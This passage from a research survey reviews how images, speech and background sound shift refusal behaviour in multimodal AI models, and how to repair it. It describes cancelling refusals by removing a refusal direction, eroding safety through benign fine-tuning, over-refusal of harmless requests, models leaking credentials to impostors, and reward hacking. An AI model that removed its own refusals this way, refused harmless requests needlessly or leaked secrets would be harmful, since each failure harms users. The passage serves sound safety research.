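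They concluded from their behavioral tests that whether a model refuses "depends primarily on the text query, not the image." Zhang, Feng and colleagues quote this sentence and call it incorrect. Their blank-image experiment, described above for one small model, covered 17 open models, five of them tested with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In the 14 settings where refusals clearly changed for both harmful and harmless requests, both rose or both fell.

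The image's content made little difference. An ordinary photograph moved the threshold about as far as a blank canvas did (the correlation across settings was 0.97). Input length doesn't explain most of the effect either, because neutral text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare the two.

Six models or modes appear in both studies. The table shows how many percentage points a blank image added to the refusal rate.

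| Model | Harmful requests (Li and colleagues) | Harmful requests (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | Harmless look-alikes (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +10.0 | +6.7 | +34.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.5 | +1.6 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.3 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | −0.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.1 | −5.8 | −3.7 |

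The two studies never differ by more than 5 points on harmful requests. The large effects are in the last column, and Li and colleagues had no requests of that kind. They kept only the 472 harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as text, which left little room for refusals to rise. If an image moved the threshold by half a standard deviation, a 50% refusal rate would rise to 69%, but a 97% rate would rise only to 99%. Their harmless questions were at the opposite extreme, with refusal rates of about 3% as text, but a blank image still raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of these from 6.1% to 15.3%.

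This ceiling can hide a model becoming stricter but not looser. For the looser settings, the choice of models seems to explain the difference, because Li and colleagues tested only one of the seven, InternVL3.5-8B. MiMo-VL, which they did not test, refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text and 69.6% with a blank image. Some rates also fell in their results, such as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's, which dropped from 79.2% to 71.8%.

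The choice of requests and models therefore explains most of the disagreement, and the rest is mainly about the word "primarily." For clear-cut requests, the text decides whether a model refuses. In Li and colleagues' data, replacing a harmful question with a harmless one lowered the average refusal rate from 93% to 3%, while a blank image changed no model's rate on harmful questions by more than 10 points. The image can matter nearly as much as the text when requests are borderline. In the Qwen3-VL-2B results given earlier, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were 50 points apart with text alone, and adding the blank image raised the harmless rate by 34 points.

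The findings about what happens inside the models are also compatible. In 19 of Zhang, Feng and colleagues' settings, the image came after the request. These models process tokens from left to right, so the image could not have changed how they represented the request, yet the threshold clearly moved in 14 of the 19. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers measured the average change a blank image made to the internal state at the last input token, then added that change to text-only requests. The model then refused 65 of 100 harmless requests, up from 44. This was about half the effect of a real image, and a random change of the same size had no clear effect. An image may therefore act late, on the same refusal mechanism that handles text. Neither study checked whether a blank image changes the activity of the 88 or so text neurons, which would test this idea directly.

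In some settings, models refuse more when given an image, which contradicts the simplest version of the representation-shift account, in which images always push internal states away from refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues do not explain what sets the direction, but their results suggest that training matters more than architecture. With a blank image, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to follow instructions became stricter, while the version trained to reason became less strict. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5 also moved in opposite directions, and the main difference between them was whether their training included safety data with images. Training isn't the only factor, since the researchers changed InternVL3.5-8B's direction just by switching on its reasoning.

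### Safety training with images

The most obvious repair is to train the model to refuse harmful requests that come with images. The standard dataset for this is VLGuard, which has 2,000 training examples of harmful and harmless image requests. Developers can mix it into the visual training or use it afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested both options on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate of unsafe replies to malicious questions with photographs fell from 61.5% to 2.0% when the data was mixed in, and to 0.2% when it was used afterwards. Scores on two tests of general ability stayed about the same or improved.

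Those ability tests contain few requests that sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. The two LLaVA versions in the blank-image study are more informative. The version called Mixed was trained with VLGuard's data, and the one called Clean was trained without it.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 |
| Mixed, text only | 87.2% | 56.8% | 0.96 |
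| Clean, blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 |
| Mixed, blank image | 95.4% | 71.9% | 1.10 |

With a blank image, training on the safety data raised refusals of harmful requests by 66 points and refusals of harmless ones by 67. Its effect on $d'$, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, was close to zero. This is a hard test, though, because VLGuard's examples look quite different from OR-Bench's requests.

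The amount and makeup of the safety data also matter. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, the four open models refused an average of 38% of harmful image requests before any additional safety training. Fine-tuning on 200 safety examples raised this to 67%. DREAM, a recipe that adds preference training to a larger safety dataset, reached 92% in a simplified reconstruction. The refusal-heavy recipe mentioned earlier reached 100% by training models to refuse some harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the resulting models often refused ordinary questions and did much worse on tests of general ability. In the erosion experiment, most of the gain in refusals disappeared after further training on ordinary image data, so a developer who continues to train a model would need to repeat the safety training or include some safety data in the new training.

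### Correcting the internal state

If refusals are still there but images keep requests from reaching them, moving the internal state back should be enough. Liu and colleagues tried this without any training. For each request, they compared the internal state with no image, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}}$, to the state with a meaningless image, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}}$. They then added the difference back whenever the model processed the real image:

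$$\mathbf{h}^* = \mathbf{h}_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, which is meant to remove the effect of having an image at all while keeping what the image shows. The share of unsafe replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, and scores on the ability tests fell by about 2 points. An average correction computed once for the whole dataset worked nearly as well, leaving 5.4% of replies unsafe.

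The method did worse when Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it. It raised the average refusal rate from 38% to only 62%, and it was one of four similar methods that each lowered scores on MMBench, a test of general image understanding, by 21% to 32%. However, their version changed every token at a single layer, while the original changed only the last token at all layers, so the poor results may be due more to that choice than to the idea. The blank-image study suggests another limit, since the same correction would presumably lower refusals in models that become stricter with an image.

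Zhang, Li and colleagues' own method, MMAligner, builds the correction into the weights through a small amount of training. It uses 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and the distance $\delta(x)$ defined above. For harmful image requests, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\delta(x)})\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\delta(x))^2\big]$$

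The first term is large when a request lies outside the refusal boundary, so it pulls the request inside. The second term grows as a request moves far past the boundary, which keeps the change small. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. Alternating training steps keep the internal states of harmless image requests close to their original values.

The average refusal rate on new MM-SafetyBench requests rose from 38% to 99.8%, with a loss of about 1% on MMBench. The results were sensitive to the balance between the two terms. Halving $\lambda_2$ lowered the average MMBench score from 70.7 to 63.8, and doubling it lowered the refusal rate to 88%. On a separate set of everyday risks that looked less like the training data, refusals rose from 24% to 75%, which is probably a better guide to what a developer would see. The repair also lasted longer than the effects of ordinary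 safety training. After the further training on ordinary image data, the models still refused 83% of harmful image requests.

MMAligner appears to increase over-refusal only slightly, but the effect is poorly measured. Refusals of ordinary harmless image requests rose from 0.4% to 1.3% on average. None of these requests resembled harmful ones, so the result doesn't show whether MMAligner makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or mostly makes it refuse more readily, as VLGuard's data did for LLaVA. Testing it on OR-Bench with a blank image would help settle this.

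### Transferring the safety signal from text

In the tests so far, the wording usually gave some sign of the danger. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests that are worded innocently and become dangerous only when combined with an image, such as a question about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item" alongside a photograph of a gun. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image.

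The researchers read 200 of the model's failures. In 37% of them, the reply ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, the model mentioned that part, for instance by naming the firearm, but helped anyway. The second group is the more promising target for a repair that works on internal states, because the model has already recognized the object and only the link from recognition to refusal is missing.

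Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), takes the model's average internal state for harmful text that it refuses and subtracts the average for risky image requests that it answers. Adding the resulting vector to the model's internal state raises refusals, but at most layers it raises them for harmless requests too. The researchers therefore chose the layer where the vector's effect on risky requests most exceeded its effect on harmless ones. In both models they examined closely, this layer came just before the ones that produce refusals. Without changing the model's weights, they then adjusted the vector to keep its effect on risky requests while minimizing its effect on harmless ones.

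The researchers tested SRT on SIUO, a benchmark in which the text and image are dangerous only in combination. Across four models, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 62% to 29%. SRT helped less on the part of the HoliSafe benchmark that pairs safe text with unsafe images, where 59% to 91% of replies remained unsafe. The most impressive result, a fall from 34% to 1.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B on VLSBench, deserves less weight because the researchers took 300 training examples from that benchmark.

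Xiao and colleagues did not report refusal rates on harmless requests, so we don't know whether their method makes models refuse more of them. They counted the SIUO replies that were both safe and helpful, and for Qwen3-VL-8B these rose from 38% to 70%. The model therefore doesn't simply refuse everything, but every SIUO request carries some risk, so this result doesn't show how it handles harmless ones. General ability changed little on two tests not used in training. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about one point out of 95 on one and almost nothing on the other. For Gemma-3-12B, the vector before adjustment lowered the score on a third test from 62.8 to 56.0. The adjustment recovered nearly all of that loss but made replies somewhat less safe, although the harmless training examples came from that same test.

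SRT and MMAligner both depend on the model already refusing harmful text requests. If it refuses few of them, there is little to transfer. Neither method can teach the model to refuse harms that exist only in images, such as sexual images that the text training never covered, so developers still need safety data with images for those cases.

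## Keeping refusals intact with speech and mixed inputs

Audio language models, like vision-language models, usually inherit their refusals from a text model. In recent audio models, speech seems to weaken these refusals only a little when the words themselves are harmful, whereas adding images makes vision-language models lose many of theirs. The bigger failures with audio occur when the danger lies in who is speaking, how they sound or what is audible in the background.

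### What carries over from text

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated which part of an audio model its refusals depend on. They used 588 harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. For each request $x$, they measured how strongly the model leaned toward refusing at the first token of its reply:

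$$G(x) = \log\frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{P_{\text{help}}(x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ is the total probability that the reply starts with a word that tends to open a refusal, such as "Sorry". $P_{\text{help}}(x)$ is the same total for words that tend to open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". On harmful speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin was 6.85, which corresponds to refusal words being about 940 times as likely as helpful ones.

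The researchers then computed a refusal direction from the spoken requests, much as Arditi and colleagues did from text, and removed it at different points in the model, one at a time. Removing it at layer 16 of 28 in the language model lowered the margin by 7.10, enough to cancel the preference for refusing. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector, where the audio enters the language model, lowered the margin by only 0.013. The largest effects were also inside the language model in the other four models.

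The model also seems to use much the same refusal mechanism for text and speech. When Foo and Lee computed the direction from text requests and removed it while the model processed speech, the effect was 99% as large as with the direction computed from speech.

Part of the effect at layer 16 comes from phrasing, because the harmless requests followed templates and the harmful ones didn't. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank to 1.79, still far more than the 0.03 at layer 8. The first token also doesn't determine the rest of the reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's. The evidence that refusal depends on the inherited text model is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single direction controls it.

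VoxSafeBench poses the same openly harmful requests as text and as speech. Wang and colleagues found that, without jailbreaks, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models they tested refused more than 91% of these requests, with little difference between text and speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused spoken requests more often (92.1%) than written English ones (82.5%).

Some other models do worse. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among requests the models understood, safety was about 31% lower with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% lower for Phi-4-Multimodal. In Pan and colleagues' tests, MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 16% of the text requests it understood and 50% of those that included speech. Whether a model still refuses harmful requests that include speech thus seems to depend heavily on the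 model.

The safety of speech models also varies by language. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmful and stereotyping requests that volunteers recorded in five languages. Across the models, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The safest model, GPT-realtime-2, gave unsafe replies only 1.1% of the time, but another 9.9% of its replies were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. The models also gave more problematic replies to written requests when these came with silence or background noise, much as a blank image makes some vision-language models less strict.

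Protecting secrets is a clear exception to the good results on VoxSafeBench. When users asked models to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro disclosed them in 24% of cases with text input and 78% with clean speech.

Further training can also erode the inherited refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on the quarter of a harmless speech dataset whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests. The share of harmful spoken requests it complied with rose from 5% to 87%. Training on a random quarter left the share at 5%. The audio encoder stayed frozen, so the damage must have happened in the language model, which fits Foo and Lee's findings.

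The evidence is less clear on which recordings do the most damage. When Roh and colleagues chose recordings that sounded similar to harmful ones, the rate rose to 35% with a quarter of the data but fell to 1.5% with half of it, so individual training runs may vary a lot. They brought the rate close to zero by training on recordings far from harmful content or by adding a written safety instruction when the model was in use.

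### Hearing a cue and acting on it

VoxSafeBench also includes requests whose words are harmless but whose sound should change the answer. In one, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. In another, someone who sounds angry asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife. Wang and colleagues told every model in advance that the right response might depend on the speaker or the background, without saying how.

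They scored the replies with the safety awareness rate (SAR):

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{N_{\text{warned}} + N_{\text{refused}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $N_{\text{warned}}$ is the number of replies that warn the user and then answer, and $N_{\text{refused}}$ is the number of refusals. A warning or refusal counts only if it mentions the cue, so generic safe replies don't count. A low SAR is therefore ambiguous. Kimi-Audio's SAR was only 1.3% for angry speakers, but the model answered just 17.5% of those requests directly, and most of its other replies were broken, off-topic or generic.

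The table compares each model's SAR with how often the model recognized the cue when asked directly. For Gemini-3-Pro, the table also gives the SAR when the cue was written out in words.

| Cue | GPT-4o-Audio: recognized | GPT-4o-Audio: SAR | Gemini-3-Pro: recognized | Gemini-3-Pro: SAR | Gemini-3-Pro: SAR with written cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 57.5% | 0.0% | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
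| Angry speaker | 26.7% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.8% | 2.7% | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 39.1% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o-Audio's results for slurred speech are the clearest case of a model recognizing a vocal cue without acting on it. It recognized the slurring in 92.8% of clips but took it into account in 2.7%, so it failed to act on a cue it could identify in at least 90% of clips. Gemini-3-Pro did the same with a child's voice in at least 44% of clips. It responded well 85% of the time when the cue was in writing, so it could usually respond appropriately to a child.

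With anger, however, Gemini-3-Pro acted on the cue only 32% of the time even when the cue was written out, whereas the best text model reached 88.8%. Gemini-3-Pro seems not to have learned to calm an angry speaker down before helping, so better detection of anger in speech alone wouldn't fix this.

The recognition scores may overstate how much the models detect without being asked. A question such as "Is the speaker a child or an adult?" directs the model to the voice, so a correct answer shows only that the model can extract the cue when asked. All the clips also apparently contained the cue, since Kimi-Audio scored 1.3% on the child question, far below chance. If so, a model that always answered "child" would get a perfect score.

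Most of the speech was synthetic, but this probably doesn't explain the failures. When three adults recorded some of the same scripts, average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. These recordings did not include children's voices or slurred speech.

Privacy can depend on sound in the same way. When a user asked about a sensitive subject, such as a stigmatized diagnosis, while other people were audible nearby, GPT-4o-Audio warned the user or held back only 8.3% of the time, though it could detect the background voices 57.5% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately 94.3% of the time, mostly by warning the user before it answered. Gemini-3-Pro did worse when it had to recognize a particular voice, and gave secrets to impostors about 36% of the time.

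### Harmless speech that sounds dangerous

Background sound can also make a request safer. For example, a question about how to kill everyone in the next room could be innocent if a video game is playing in the background. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 clips in which the speech sounds harmful on its own but harmless with the background sound, along with further versions in different voices, emotions and speeds. In a sample of the clips, human reviewers judged 92% of the speech harmful in isolation and 95% of the full clips harmless.

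All 12 models refused some of these harmless clips, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini-2.5. To measure how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the researchers played the speech without the background, which made it harmful. The scores imply that Gemini-3 refused about 56% of the harmful clips and 44% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% and 18%. The corresponding values of $d'$, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of clip, are 0.3 and 1.9.

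Only the harmless clips had background noise, so a model could refuse fewer of them just because the noise masks the words. Qwen2-Audio's lead therefore may not reflect better understanding. A control with the same speech over irrelevant noise would distinguish the two explanations.

There is better evidence that models neglect what the background means. When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background sound, the average over-refusal rate fell in every model. A prompt that told models to analyze the background before answering also helped, cutting GPT-Audio's refusals of harmless clips from 43% to 18%. That comparison didn't include harmful clips, so the prompt may have lowered refusals of those too. A prompt that stressed safety raised refusals of harmless clips to as much as 100% for some models. The safety instruction that repaired Roh and colleagues' fine-tuned models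 could also increase refusals of harmless requests.

### Steering defenses

Steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state as it runs, might offer finer control than a prompt. Yang and colleagues tried it on three open models, subtracting a direction associated with refusing. The models refused fewer harmless clips but also fewer harmful ones, and the overall balance got worse.

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to increase refusals of harmful speech without causing models to refuse harmless requests. They paired harmful spoken requests with similar-sounding harmless ones, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. On these pairs, a defensive prompt borrowed from vision-language models raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 90%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 22% to 64%.

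They then tested two steering vectors computed from speech, and both backfired. The first pointed from harmful requests toward harmless ones, and adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers from 52% to 84%. Lin and colleagues blame the way audio models represent speech, but Arditi and colleagues' work suggests a simpler explanation. The refusal direction points from harmless requests toward harmful ones, so adding a vector that points the other way should suppress refusals.

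The second vector pointed from harmful requests the model had answered toward those it had refused. Harmful answers rose to 91%, although the vector should have reduced them. This result is better evidence against vectors computed from speech, although one such vector strongly increased Qwen2.5-Omni's lean toward refusing in Foo and Lee's experiments.

Lin and colleagues' own method, SARSteer, gets its vector from text. They ran each harmful spoken request twice, once as it was and once with the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." attached, and took the average difference in internal state, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. To protect harmless requests, they then removed the part of the vector that overlaps with the main ways in which harmless requests differ from one another:

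$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\perp} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^{\top})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, and the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ are the ten main directions of variation among harmless spoken requests. Adding a small multiple of $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\perp}$ cut Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers from 52% to 11%. Its balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, rose from 70% to 80%.

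The vector came from 100 pairs in the same collection as that test. On pairs from a different collection, Qwen2-Audio's balanced rate stayed at 85%, while Kimi-Audio's rose from 61% to 87%. Kimi-Audio had given no harmful answers on that collection to begin with, so it probably improved by answering more of the harmless requests.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, also used vectors derived from text to increase refusals of unsafe images and video. They found that differences between modalities push safe inputs toward refusal too, unless the method corrects for them. Like the image methods based on internal states, text-derived steering relies on refusals the model already has, so it offers no obvious way to teach a model that a child's voice should change the answer.

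### Safety training with mixed inputs

Some models accept text, images and speech together, and safety training on one combination of inputs may not protect the others. Pan and colleagues tested this with MiniCPM-o-2.6, using two text datasets and two image-text datasets. For each dataset, they measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's original safety score and a perfect score.

| Training data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
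|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-Harmless (text) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 28.0% | 12.7% | 18.3% | 12.5% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 48.0% | 69.0% | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 48.0% | 60.6% | 51.7% | 54.2% |

Each dataset helped most on the combination it contained. The text datasets were at most about half as effective when the request included an image. The image datasets did at least as well as the text datasets on every combination, and closed over half the gap for speech, even though they contained none. A developer who can collect only one kind of safety data should therefore probably choose data with images and text.

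Even after the image training, the model gave harmful answers to 20% to 25% of the three-input requests it understood. Some of the gains may also come from over-refusal, which this safety score doesn't penalize. Three defenses that need no training helped less. They closed at most 35% of the gap on any combination of inputs, and 5% to 20% for speech with text.

To cover the missing combinations, Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into all four forms in the table and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the eight resulting datasets. When tested on the form they had trained on, these copies did only slightly better than models trained on the original data. The gains were smallest for requests that combined an image, speech and text, so the same amount of matching data helps less when the inputs are more complex.

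This makes it hard to cover every combination separately. Text, images, audio and video can combine in 15 ways, and each further kind of input roughly doubles the number. Training on a mixture of combinations might work better than these results suggest, since each copy was trained on only one form. But converting text can't produce examples in which a slurred voice or a bystander changes the right answer, because the original text lacks those cues. Developers would have to write such examples from scratch, along with examples in which the sound shows that alarming words are harmless.

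## Collecting preferences when the answer depends on an image or a sound

When a question comes with an image, which of two answers is better should depend on what the image shows. But the training losses for DPO and reward models don't require the model to use the image. They fall as the model learns to tell the better answer from the worse one, even if it does so from the wording alone. A developer can therefore train on image data, see the scores rise, and end up with a model that has learned little from the images.

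### DPO with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much DPO depends on images. They trained one copy of Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, each with an image, a question and two answers. They trained a second copy on the same pairs with every image deleted. On MMHalBench, a test of whether models describe things that aren't in the picture, the copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

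The result is less striking than it sounds because DPO barely helped Bunny, raising its score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 on a test with only 96 images. With gains this small, training with and without images could produce similar scores even if the images had contributed something. But standard DPO also failed to improve with more data, which is consistent with it failing to learn most of the information in the pairs.

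Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how the loss allows this. For a prompt $x$ and image $m$, a model's preference for the better answer $y_w$ over the worse answer $y_l$ splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x,m)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}}_{\text{what the image adds}}$$

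DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the model can do this by using the image or the wording alone. If the rejected answers tend to share a habit of phrasing, the model can lower its loss by avoiding that habit, without learning to check the image.

Feng and colleagues also compared a LLaVA model's internal states for ordinary images and for the same images with key content hidden. The two sets of states largely overlapped both before and after DPO.

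### Pairs that differ only in the image

Wang and colleagues' repair, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,m_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x,m_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,m_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x,m_l)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a random crop covering less than 20% of it. Both sides have the same answer, so the model can't lower the loss by preferring one wording over another. If training makes that answer more likely by the same factor with either image, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at $\log 2$.

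The method also adds an "anchor", a term that penalizes the model if the better answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Standard DPO uses only the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can make both less likely as long as the worse one's likelihood falls further.

With both additions, Bunny's MMHalBench score rose to 2.96, and the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 56% under DPO to 42%. Without the image pairs the score was 2.36, and without the anchor it was 2.50, so the image pairs mattered more. About half of the improvement over DPO came from one of the eight question types, questions that contain a false claim about the image. On another benchmark, AMBER, the model's descriptions covered 67% of the objects in the image, compared with 74% under DPO, so some of the drop in hallucinations may come from saying less.

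Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that, with images, the term that cancels in DPO's derivation becomes $\beta\log Z(x,m)$, which cancels only if both sides of a pair have the same image. When the images differ, $\beta\log Z(x,m_w) - \beta\log Z(x,m_l)$ is left over, and mDPO drops it.

Their method, SymMPO, avoids the problem by always comparing two answers to the same image. It pairs each image $m$ with a similar image $m'$ that has its own correct answer $y'$:

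$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m,y)-r(m,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(m',y')-r(m',y)\big)$$

where $r$ is DPO's implied reward, with the prompt left out for brevity. Suppose one photograph shows two dogs and a similar one shows three. "Two dogs" is the better answer to the first and the worse answer to the second, so a general liking for either phrase helps with one term and hurts with the other. A further term keeps the two reward gaps similar in size.

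The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs.

| | Original | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score (out of 6) | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| AMBER accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with hallucinated objects | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Both image-based methods clearly beat DPO on AMBER, where the model answers short questions about an image. SymMPO beats mDPO only slightly, and its symmetric comparison contributes little, since accuracy fell only to 81.7% without it. The theoretical flaw in mDPO therefore seems to matter little in practice.

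Plain DPO did best on Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their training answers, which were based on machine-written captions that missed fine details. But DPO used the same training data, so this doesn't explain why DPO did better. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Bunny, mDPO beat DPO on this benchmark, so the ranking probably depends on the model and the training data.

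Later work has mostly changed how developers choose the pairs. Wang and colleagues had found that an unrelated photograph makes a poor $m_l$, probably because it is too easy to spot. *PEA-DPO* hides random patches of the original image several times and keeps the version that has lost the most meaning, as measured by a separate image model. This reduced hallucinations on three benchmarks.

The pairs also need a balance of correct and misleading images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) applied DPO to 1,834 pairs in which an image of a written passage supported a false answer. The model then followed misleading images less often, but its existing bias toward text grew stronger in one ordering of the inputs. A model trained only on examples where the image is wrong may learn to discount images in general.

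### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

Reward models can pick up the same fault, and standard accuracy tests may not reveal it. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained two reward models on each of three public preference datasets, one on the full data and one with the images deleted. They tested each reward model with and without images, on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The table shows how often each one gave the better answer a higher score.

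| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points, so the wording alone was almost enough to pick out the better answer. The last row shows that models trained with images also learned to rely on wording.

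POVID's construction suggests how this happens. It creates worse answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, which often adds details irrelevant to the question. A reward model can learn to penalize irrelevant details without looking at the picture. Length is another clue, but text-only models still did well when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers.

These clues don't carry over to other data. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1% when each full reward model was tested on the two datasets it hadn't trained on. On one dataset, the model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, which is worse than guessing.

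The datasets differ in other ways, so this drop alone doesn't prove that text shortcuts were responsible. Li and colleagues therefore split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model got the pair right. On average, the full model was 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap would exist even without text shortcuts, because some pairs are hard for any model.

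Their repair provides better evidence. They trained a full model and a text-only model side by side, and weighted each pair in the full model's training by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model finds a pair easy, with a loss of 0.1 against the full model's 0.4, the weight is 0.2. If the text-only model struggles, with a loss of 1.5 against 0.5, the weight is 0.75. The full model thus learns mostly from pairs that wording can't settle, and developers can discard the text-only model afterwards.

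Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The data stayed the same and only the weights changed, so shortcuts probably caused a large part of the original drop. *DA-DPO* (2026) similarly adjusts DPO training to the difficulty of each pair.

The shortcuts also affect how useful a reward model is. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question and a reward model choose one. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, the vision-language model scored 43.4 without selection. When the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the answers, the score fell to 39.9, even though that reward model was 87% accurate on its own dataset. With the reweighted version, the score rose to 44.5. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise found that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks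 does not always mean better selection of a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse through reward hacking, as has happened with image generators.

### Rating the same answers as text and as speech

Developers of speech models often convert text preference data to audio with a speech synthesizer. This assumes that people who hear two answers will prefer the same one as people who read them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested this assumption on 100 prompts, each with two answers. One group read the answers and another heard them in a neutral synthetic voice. Both groups rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100, with about nine ratings per answer in each group.

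The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and near 0 if their ratings are mostly noise. For a single rater it was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text. Averaging over more raters improves it according to

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

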